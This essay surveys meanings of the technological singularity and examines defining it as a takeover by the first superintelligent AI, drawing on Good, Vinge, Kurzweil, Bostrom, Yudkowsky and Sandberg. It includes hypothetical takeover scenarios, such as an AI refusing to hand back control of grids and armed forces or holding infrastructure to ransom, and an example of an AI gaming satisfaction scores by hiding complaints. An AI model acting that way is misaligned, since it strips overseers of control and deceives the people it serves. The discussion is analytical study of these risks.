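# The Singularity as a Takeover by the First Superintelligent AI

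## What is the singularity supposed to be?

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a supposed turning point in history that technology would bring about, usually through machines more intelligent than people. Those who use the term agree that life afterwards would be radically different, but they agree on little else. Some use it to mean a general speeding-up of technology, while others mean a single event, such as the arrival of the first machine that can outthink every human. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of AI to newcomers, people have used the term inconsistently, and AI safety researchers no longer use it much. The term came back into fashion in 2026, when several heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun.

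### How the word came into use

The first known use of the term is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, had died in February 1957. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on in the form people knew.

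Ulam's sentence gives little support to the later ideas about the singularity. It does not mention intelligent machines, and Ulam does not say which of the two men chose the word. He also says that von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War were amazingly accurate, but that he was wrong to think another calamity was extremely likely straight after it.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", never a singularity. He added the proviso that the first machine be docile enough to stay under control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent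 Machine* (Good, 1965) also claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. He later recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece on the idea in the magazine *Omni*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, gives as the earliest citation in this sense. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change nobody could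 see into, which he compared to "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. As a science fiction writer, he also complained that a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA sponsored. He listed four routes to an intellect above the human level: a single computer might "wake up", a large network might do so together with its users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He said he would be surprised if such an intellect appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the human era to end soon afterwards. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about very fast ordinary progress. Vinge considered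 the superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience and moved its meaning back towards ordinary technological progress. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil bases his argument on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. He illustrates it with lily pads that double every few days. The lake's owner sees no danger while they cover less than one percent of the water and goes on holiday, but seven more doublings multiply their area by 128 and fill the lake. Kurzweil believes that technology as a whole grows this way.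 He estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

Some of his evidence is better than the rest. The falling price of computation is measurable, but the claim about all of history rests on fifteen lists of key events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. People who compile such lists know the recent past in much more detail than the distant past, and that alone would produce some of the shrinking.

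Kurzweil also predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he explains that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He puts the human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second. With the population rounded up to ten billion, all brains together perform 10^26, and a billion times that is 10^35. So 2045 is the year in which he projects that a hardware trend will reach this number. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, similarly reads the argument as an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation it takes to disrupt society. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought hardware was a poor guide because finding the right algorithms was the harder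 problem.

Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines, and he describes the resulting civilization as still human, so his version of the singularity involves no takeover.

### Why one word has several meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, which is 10 at x = 0.1, 1,000 at x = 0.001, and undefined at x = 0. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density. The centre is surrounded by a boundary called the event horizon. No light escapes from inside it, so nobody outside can see in.

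A futurist can borrow three ideas from this: growth that shoots up without limit, the failure of the known rules, and a boundary that nobody can see past. Strictly speaking, the third belongs to the horizon and not to the singularity. In history, the three need not occur together. Technology could grow explosively along a path that somebody had foreseen, and a slow change could take everyone by surprise.

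Vinge mostly borrowed the ideas that the rules fail at a singularity and that we can't see past it. The writer Stewart Brand did the same in *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999), quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that scientific laws and prediction both fail at a singularity. The phrase "essential singularity" in Ulam's memoir also fits this reading, whether or not he intended it. In mathematics, this is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it takes almost every possible value and doesn't reliably approach infinity.

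Kurzweil took from the mathematical term the idea of a curve that shoots upward, but an exponential curve has no singularity. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about 10^30 times larger after a hundred, and it is still finite at every date. Kurzweil concedes this. He claims that growth will become so steep that it looks like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their own minds. He also writes of a "knee of the curve", where slow growth becomes explosive, but an exponential has no such point, because the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes.

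Growth by doubling can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the doublings come faster and faster. Chalmers quotes an argument for this kind of growth that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, never exceeds four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time. That would be a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Chalmers acknowledges that this cannot literally happen, because physics limits how fast anything can compute. He thinks the process might still carry speed and intelligence far beyond the human level before it met those limits, and that this is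 close enough to excuse the name.

Meanwhile, the word had spread to people who cared little for the original comparison. In 1989 the science fiction writer Marc Stiegler used it for a time when technology changes so quickly that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up, which doesn't require a superhuman mind. Brand found enthusiasts for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter molecule by molecule, who expected the turning point to be the first tiny machine that could copy itself. A *New Yorker* writer in 2011 defined the singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as human intelligence, a much lower threshold than Vinge's. By 2012 the blogger Nikola Danaylov had compiled a long list of variants in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, with the seventeenth place left empty for readers to add their own.

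Chalmers distinguished a loose sense of "singularity" (fast change with unpredictable results) from a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity), and he took Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning. Many people still use the other senses.

### Superintelligence, self-improvement, takeoff and misalignment

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains that matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make the term standard, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills in his 1997 definition. The chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that same year was not a superintelligence, because it could only play chess. Chalmers has a stricter definition, which requires an intellect at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Speed alone may not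 be enough. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

In recursive self-improvement, each AI system helps build a better one. Suppose an AI finds a way to train its successor with half the computing power. The developers use the freed computing power to make the successor more capable, and it finds a further improvement that the first system would have missed. In Good's intelligence explosion, this loop is strong enough to take AI far past the human level in a short time. The loop can also be weak if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

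Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow one takes years or decades. Vinge mentions a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the great changes arrive within hours, about as fast as anyone has imagined. In a slow takeoff, a government might have time to hold elections, pass laws and see how they worked before it ended. The word "slow" is misleading, though, because the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who predicts a slow takeoff, expects growth that starts out smooth and ends up extremely fast, according to AISafety.info.

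An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Suppose a company that wants happy customers trains an AI to raise its customer satisfaction scores, and the AI learns to discard complaints before anyone counts them. The AI is competent at getting high scores, but that isn't what the company wanted. With a weak system, this is a nuisance that somebody notices and fixes. The worry is that a superintelligent system might be better at hiding the complaints than anyone is at finding them.

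### Where AI stands in late 2026

Forecasts in this area have a poor record. Good's deadline passed in 2000. Yudkowsky forecast in 1996 that it would happen in 2021, but he disowned that forecast long before then. Vinge's window has four years left. Some forecasts may also prove too cautious. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but the situation began to look very different less than 15 years later.

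AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on their own, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It has also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. In September, OpenAI, a rival company, had released a solution to another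 celebrated problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Almost no human alive could solve such problems, but a superintelligence would have to do as well in nearly all fields, not just a few. The code is perhaps more relevant to the singularity, because some of what AI writes at these companies is used to build the next AI.

The older definitions of the singularity leave mostly open who would be in charge afterwards. Technology could accelerate wildly while people still ran the world, and so, at least in principle, could an intelligence explosion happen with people in charge. A blunter definition is that the singularity is the moment when the first superintelligent AI takes control of the world. Is this definition right, and could such a takeover happen?

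## What does it mean to define the singularity as a takeover by the first AI?

Under this definition, the singularity is the moment when the first superintelligent AI gains lasting control of the world, against people's wishes or without asking them. The definition has six conditions. The AI is the first of its kind, is superintelligent, and acts as one agent. The AI itself, rather than its owners, holds control, and that control is worldwide and lasting.

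Defining the singularity as a takeover ties the word to an outcome that may never happen. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that cures most diseases, doubles the world economy every year and does whatever its makers ask. Vinge would call that a singularity because his criterion is superhuman intelligence. Under the takeover definition, there would be no singularity unless the AI later took control. The two definitions can also give different dates. If an AI became superintelligent in March and took control the following January, Vinge would date the singularity ten months earlier than the takeover definition does.

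### The six conditions

The word "first" means that the takeover would come when nobody had any experience of superintelligence. Without it, the definition would also cover a takeover by, say, the fortieth superintelligence, after twenty years in which the earlier ones had caused no trouble. By then people would have laws, habits and probably other AIs to help them resist. It may be hard to say which AI is the first, because AI companies run many copies of one model at the same time, and two rival companies might reach superintelligence in the same week.

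An AI might also take control without being superintelligent. Armstrong (2017), in *Introduction to the Technological Singularity*, considers AI of roughly human ability and finds several plausible ways it could become extremely powerful, not all of which require superintelligence. A hypothetical system might be better than any person at breaking into computers but mediocre at most other tasks. If it could hold every government's weapons and power stations to ransom, it would have a great deal of power.

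*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes takeover-seeking as an attempt by "an AI or set of AIs", which leaves the number open. The number matters to humans. If twelve AIs ran the world and bargained with one another, humans would no longer be in charge, but they might still play one AI off against another, as small countries do with large ones. Under a single AI, they would have no rival AI to turn to.

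The AI also has to hold the control itself. If a president ruled the world with the help of an obedient superintelligence, billions of people would lose their say just as completely, but a human would be in charge. The two cases differ in whether the AI would obey an order from its owner that conflicts with its own plans, but it may be a long time before anyone gives such an order. If an AI's advice is so good that ministers always follow it, the AI might already have control without the ministers noticing.

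An AI could control the world without issuing orders to everybody as a government might. A reader commenting on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 blog post about AI, says that an AI rules once nothing can stop it from getting its way. Humans have this kind of control over gorillas, a comparison the futurist David Wood makes in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* Nobody gives gorillas instructions, but their survival over the next hundred years depends on what people decide to do with the forests. An AI that controlled only one country would be in a weaker position, because it would still face other countries' armies, spies and AIs.

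A takeover by the first AI counts as the singularity only if the AI's control lasts. If an AI seized the world's computer networks on Monday and lost them on Thursday, when engineers cut the power, people would remember a terrible week, but it would not be a turning point in history. This requirement makes the singularity hard to date, because nobody knows on the day of a takeover whether it will last. One solution is to count control as lasting once no rival is strong enough to end it, which people could at least try to judge at the time.

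### Two senses of "emergent"

People sometimes call the first superintelligence "emergent", which can mean either that it has newly arrived or that it arose unplanned from many parts that were not intelligent in that way themselves. These meanings are easy to confuse, and Wood's chapter for Transpolitica contains both. He defines the singularity as triggered by the "emergence" of AIs more intelligent than humans, meaning their arrival, however it comes about. Later he suggests that such an AI might appear by accident, when people combine existing hardware and software and the resulting network turns out to be far more intelligent than any of its modules. He compares this to a chemical reaction with an unexpected product.

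In 1993 Vinge imagined that a network might "wake up", which would be an accident of this kind. He thought the internet was advancing faster than the other projects he listed and might bring about the singularity first. He also thought the event might surprise the researchers who caused it, and he imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters.

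The internet has not woken up in the 33 years since, and today's most capable systems come from companies that set out to build them at enormous expense. Vinge's scenario of researchers surprised by what they build has held up better. Developers train a modern AI and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than programming its abilities one by one. The first superintelligence could therefore be emergent in both senses, if a company tried to build a somewhat better model and got one much better than it expected.

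The takeover definition requires only the first sense, since an AI that somebody built on purpose could also take control. But people would be less prepared for one that arose by accident, because a company that expects a superintelligence can isolate and test it before connecting it to anything. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1964 story "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone network comes to life and starts taking over, and nobody had thought to test it for intelligence beforehand.

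Neither sense implies that the AI is conscious. Wood, writing for Transpolitica, rejects some people's definition of the singularity as the moment when an AI becomes self-aware, because it conflates two things. An AI might be able to examine and improve its own code, which could speed up progress a great deal. It might also have feelings, as mammals do, but the dangers he discusses come from greater intelligence and do not depend on feelings.

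### From Butler's machines to Bostrom's singleton

People expected machines to rule the world long before anyone called this a singularity. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machines only four years after Darwin had published it. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that people selected among machines as nature selects among animals. He compared the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to an organ that has lost its use, because the knob had once been a broad foot that kept the hot bowl from marking the table.

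Butler concluded that people were breeding their own successors. In time humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and they would probably live quite well, because the machines would need people to feed and repair them and to help them reproduce. In his letter, machines gain power as a class over the ages, as more people spend their lives tending them, and no single machine seizes it. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and if that was impossible, he said, the servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was, but his last point is a good one, because people can lose control to something they depend on even if it never tries to rule them.

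Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected machines to take control much sooner. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He referred to Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which expands Butler's letter into three chapters and describes a cautious people who ban machinery.

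Turing's "therefore" assumes that clever machines would end up in charge, but he did not explain how. He also spoke of machines in the plural, so his prediction is closer to Butler's than to a takeover by one AI. On Transpolitica, Wood interprets the conversations between machines as an early picture of AIs improving AIs. That reads rather a lot into the remark, since students also sharpen their wits by talking to each other, without changing how their brains are designed.

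The idea of a single first machine appears in a 1965 paper by Good, who wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The makers would have to ask the machine how to control it and trust the answer, because Good did not assume they would already know. He does not discuss in this passage what would happen if the machine were not docile, but a takeover is an obvious possibility.

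Vinge complained that Good had understood the runaway growth of intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered physical extinction one possible end to the human era, but that era could also end without a takeover by AI. In two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, the new superhumans are people enhanced by computers or by biology, and he thought it very likely that enhancing people would be much easier than building a superhuman AI from nothing. He also liked the idea of a universe full of "benevolent gods" who would grant every safe wish, and he admitted that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them.

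Yudkowsky's essay "The First World Takeover" (2008) is about the origin of life, though its title suggests an AI seizing power. He wrote it as part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else. He argues that for nine billion years after the Big Bang, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass this advantage on to other stars. Then a molecule, or perhaps a ring of chemicals that helped one another form, began to copy itself, and some of the copies contained errors. A few of these were better at copying, and their own copies varied in turn.

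Yudkowsky illustrates this with invented numbers. If the chance of such a pattern forming was 10^-30, and it then made ten billion copies of itself, the chance of coming across the pattern rose to 10^-20. He thinks the copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies, because they amounted to a cumulative search for better designs, which eventually produced birds and people. The first replicator was only a handful of atoms, but it took over the world in the sense that everything alive descends from it.

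In a comment on Hanson's reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he would compare the arrival of self-improving AI only to the dawn of life, and only to convey the size of the event. He was right to be careful, because the comparison gives weak support to the idea of a first-AI takeover. The first replicator had no competition, and Yudkowsky himself remarks that nothing else in the universe was even trying. A superintelligence would have to compete with governments, companies and other AIs. The replicator also lost its position, since Yudkowsky concedes that evolution really took over and that few copies of the original are still around. If AI followed the same course, the first superintelligence would start something enormous but then lose out to its own descendants.

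Hanson comes closer to this definition in the debate when he summarizes Yudkowsky's view that a single computer might go within days from below human intelligence to "so smart it could take over the world". Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss this as a "hard takeoff". They use the word "singularity" in a different sense. Yudkowsky objects to applying it to the human brain, farming, industry and self-improving AI alike, because he argues that anyone who groups these together has almost assumed that AI will behave like the others.

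Many writers now use Nick Bostrom's terms for the result of a takeover. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A successful takeover by the first AI would produce a singleton, but a democratic world government that no state could defy would also be one.

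Later descriptions of the singleton loosen some of the six conditions. According to the *Singleton* entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, the agency at the top need not manage everything below it. It could permit many forms of organization, or it could destroy civilization as soon as it came to power. The entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. By that standard, a hundred thousand copies of one AI could count as a single agent if they shared goals and did not fight each other.

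In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder might not use that advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world, though its lead may not have been decisive. An AI might have a decisive advantage for years and still leave people in charge. It is unclear whether the singularity would then have happened. If control means the power to do what one wants, the AI would already have it, and people would run the world only because the AI let them.

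### Who defines the singularity this way?

Hardly anyone, and none of the writers from Butler to Bostrom, formally defines the singularity as a takeover by the first AI. Some authors do define it by a loss of human control. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, does so in his foreword to *The Technological Singularity*, a 2017 essay collection, but he had been giving similar warnings for twenty years. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, recalls that in *March of the Machines* (1997) Warwick put the robots of the day at the level of an insect and predicted that they would reach the level of a cat, then a human, and soon surpass their designers. In an article for *Times Higher Education*, Warwick told readers to be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. He thought switching the machines off would not be an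 option, because an army that did so in wartime would be helpless and the internet was already too big to switch off.

People can lose control without anyone else gaining it. Nobody controls a forest fire, for example, but when hijackers seize a plane, they gain the control that the pilots lose. Warwick's internet that nobody can switch off and the "exponential runaway" that Vinge feared are like the fire. Warwick's human farms are like the hijacking, because whoever runs the farms has control. A definition that mentions only the loss of control covers both kinds of case, but in a takeover by the first AI, the AI must also gain control.

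Wood comes closer to the takeover definition in the third of the four usages he distinguishes on Transpolitica. In this usage, humans fall to second place behind superintelligent AIs, and their fate depends on what the AIs do. Wood calls this a "takeover" and credits Turing with foreseeing it. But he writes about AIs in general and gives the first one no special role. His own definition is an unprecedented break in history set off by AIs more intelligent than humans. The break lasts at most about a decade, and its outcome is practically impossible to foresee. Wood does expect humans to have lost control by then, but he doesn't make that part of the definition. A definition that makes the outcome unforeseeable can hardly specify that one AI ends up in charge.

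Other authors use words that sound like a takeover but mean something weaker. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan's book is also called *The Technological Singularity*. According to Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*, the singularity will arrive if intelligent machines, enhanced biological minds or both overtake humans. They could overtake humans in this sense without controlling them.

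The takeover is mostly a popular meaning, and fiction probably did much to spread it. Robots kill most of humanity in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot". A film about an obedient superintelligence would also be less exciting. Bishop, who doubts that computers can ever match the whole human mind, mentions a vision of "a future mankind subjugated by evil machines" in brackets when he introduces the singularity, but he defines it in terms of AI exceeding human performance on all tasks. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity* attributes warnings that robots will take over daily life, or drive humanity to extinction, to "extreme interpretations" of the idea.

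## How does this differ from the intelligence explosion and the event horizon?

Hardly anyone defines the singularity as a takeover. Two researchers, one in 2007 and the other in 2010, listed the word's meanings, and together their lists cover nearly every serious use. Neither list includes a takeover by the first superintelligent AI.

### Three schools and nine meanings

Yudkowsky (2007) identified three schools of thought about the singularity. He gave each a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

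The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological change speeds up further change, so people who expect the next thirty years to bring only as much change as the last thirty will be wrong. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil is the school's best-known member.

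The event horizon school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all the progress so far. It holds that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past and be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as smart as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. He attributes the school to Vinge and considers its view the original meaning of "singularity."

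Yudkowsky places Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim extends Good's idea of machines that design better machines to any technology that increases intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises far above the human level before it reaches any physical limit.

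A person can believe the core claims of all three schools, but their strong claims contradict each other. Suppose someone predicts what computers will do in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the intelligence explosion school would expect progress to be much faster than that trend, and the event horizon school would say nobody can make the forecast. Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three schools together into "Singularity paste".

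Yudkowsky also thought that a definition needs an argument behind it. The Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky asked why that moment would be interesting. The takeover definition has the same weakness on its own, because it names an event without giving a reason to expect it. Good's loop gives a reason to expect an intelligence explosion. A takeover school would have to argue that the first superintelligence will be far ahead of everyone else, that it could use its lead to take control, and that it would want to.

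Three years later the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings. They include Yudkowsky's three, though Sandberg calls the event horizon the "prediction horizon". The others are technology that helps build better technology, the emergence of superintelligence, a phase transition to a new form of organization, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the inflexion point where growth begins to slow, and infinite progress in finite time. Sandberg says few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible.

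The singularity can fall in different centuries depending on which of these meanings is used. Sandberg mentions that D. J. LePoire tried to measure progress in physics by sorting its results into subfields and fitting S-shaped curves to them. The overall curve was steepest around 1925, so if the singularity is the inflection point, physics had its singularity then.

Two of the nine categories come close to a takeover. The emergence of superintelligence requires a superintelligent AI to exist but not to take control, so it would be complete on the day the AI first ran, even on a computer with no connection to anything. Sandberg's phase transition includes the case in which posthuman or artificial intelligences succeed humanity. This seems closer to a takeover, but they could succeed humanity without seizing control from it. The category also covers changes in which no single agent takes over.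 When cells evolved into many-celled bodies, a new level of control appeared above the cells, rudimentary at first and tighter as the cells specialized. Some theorists expect people to join into a superorganism in the same way, and its controller would then consist partly of the people it controlled.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, later looks for common ground among accounts of the singularity and also leaves out control. He concludes that all careful accounts share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, by which he means a turning point in human history. He compares this discontinuity to a black hole's event horizon, which hides what is inside and lets nothing out. The second property, that there is no way back, is more useful to someone who defines the singularity as a takeover.

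### Speed, foresight and power

An intelligence explosion is about how fast ability grows, an event horizon is about what people can know in advance, and a takeover is about who can overrule whom. Researchers would test for an explosion by measuring whether gains in AI ability were taking less and less time. They would look for an event horizon in forecasters' records. If people who used to forecast well five years ahead now did no better than chance at one year, the horizon would have moved closer. Somebody would have to try and fail to stop the AI from doing something to detect a takeover.

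An event horizon also depends on who is making the prediction. A chip designer can predict the future of computers further ahead than a farmer can, and a person with an enhanced brain might predict further than either. Whether an AI has control is the same for everyone, since an AI that controls the electricity supply controls it for both the chip designer and the farmer.

A prediction horizon can arise without superhuman intelligence. Sandberg describes a market model by Hamacher, with traders of ordinary intelligence, in which the price sets the next quantity and that quantity sets the next price. For some supply and demand curves the sequence is chaotic, so small errors in the forecaster's starting figures grow exponentially. If the error doubles every month, an error of 0.1 percent in today's price will exceed 100 percent after ten months, and halving the initial error extends the forecast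 by only one month.

An intelligence explosion could happen without a takeover, most obviously if the superintelligence obeyed its makers. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* includes stranger cases, drawn from comments that Robin Hanson invited in 1998 and Vinge's replies to them. Michael Nielsen doubted that an AI would come to dominate, and he compared the relationship between superhumans and humans to the one between humans and bacteria. Vinge liked the comparison, since people are far more intelligent than bacteria but have never brought them under control. He joked that one could argue that the bacteria rule. He also suggested that superintelligences might not want to live in the same places as people. They might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster, although he worried that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might be left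 behind on Earth.

Bacteria survive human attempts to kill them because there are so many of them and they evolve within days. Humans have neither advantage, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. It still shows that a huge gap in intelligence does not by itself put the smarter party in control.

There could also be a takeover without an explosion. Sandberg has a model that he calls "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows in a straight line:

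Y(t) = a + bt

Here a is the machines' starting intelligence, b is how much they gain each year, and t is the number of years. They reach the human level, X, when t = (X − a)/b. To take invented numbers, if humans are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines draw level after 45 years. If all humans fall between 95 and 105, the machines are below every human for 42.5 years, pass through the human range in five, and then exceed everyone. Sandberg quotes Vinge's joke that computers will one day be as smart as humans, "but only briefly". He adds that people notice differences in intelligence much more when they are near their own level. He therefore models how clever the machines seem as e^(a+bt), which grows exponentially even though their actual intelligence grows at a constant rate.

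The name of this model is misleading because the model describes machines becoming more intelligent than people (when Y passes X), not taking control from them. The equation doesn't determine who owns infrastructure such as power stations. Chess programs have long played better than any human, but people still decide when to run them.

Sandberg treats an economic model by Hanson as another linear singularity. At first AI is expensive, so firms buy ordinary computers, which make skilled workers more useful. Once AI is cheap enough to replace those workers, wages fall along with the price of computers. The change could take only a few years, and the economy would then double in months, although the model does not assume that technology improves faster as the economy grows. Whether people become richer depends on whether they keep their share of the capital. They could lose every job and still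 live very well if they owned the machines, and if they lost the machines, the new owners might be other people rather than AI.

A takeover by the first superintelligent AI could follow from steady progress, without an intelligence explosion, but it would also require political decisions. Suppose AI improves by the same amount every year for sixty years, and no AI helps to design the next. Governments hand over the ports, the electricity grid and eventually the armed forces, each time because the AI does the job better than the staff. In the sixtieth year, a model becomes superintelligent and refuses to give up control of any of them.

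An event horizon could arrive with no AI in charge. Yudkowsky's event horizon school counts brain-computer interfaces among the ways to improve on human intelligence. Suppose five thousand scientists received implants and became so much more intelligent that nobody else could follow their journals. Other people could not predict what came next, but the minds responsible would be human. If the scientists then designed better implants, they would also start an intelligence explosion. In a message to the mailing list, Vinge warned that enhancement could take people by surprise, because the research behind it might not look relevant to the public. Eden thinks the failure to separate this kind of singularity from the AI kind has caused endless confusion, since writers usually present enhanced humans as a utopia and superintelligent AI as a threat.

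### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The takeover definition seems to clash with the event horizon. If nobody can foresee anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody can foresee that an AI will run it.

Bostrom raised a version of this problem in the 1998 discussion. He found three distinct claims in Vinge's writing: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that what followed would be unpredictable. He asked whether, if the first two came true but the aftermath proved easy to predict, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another.

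He also doubted that the aftermath would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. Its makers would probably choose its values, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict what it would do with the matter it reached. He also argued that if nothing about the aftermath could be known, it would be pointless to try to bring the singularity about in a good way, because nobody could tell which way was good.

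Vinge gave up some ground in his replies and reduced his idea to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for a few more years, and progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He treated near-vertical progress as a plausible side effect and said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

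Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and thought the real dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might build superhuman AI and an almost unimaginable world given a billion years, but Vinge expected the AI within decades and the unimaginable world within a few years of that.

Vinge's milder claim conflicts much less with the takeover definition, because "less understandable" leaves room for some predictions, and a takeover might be one of them. Vinge wrote that his two points did not specify or restrict the form of the post-human world, so his definition neither includes a takeover nor rules one out.

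The Deep Blue example can also support the takeover theorist. A spectator who cannot guess a single move of a very strong player can still guess who will win. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points from their games is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 rating points gives 64 percent, a lead of 400 gives 91 percent, and a lead of 800 gives 99 percent. Using this formula requires no knowledge of openings. Similarly, a takeover theorist can be confident that a superintelligence would get control without being able to predict how it would do so.

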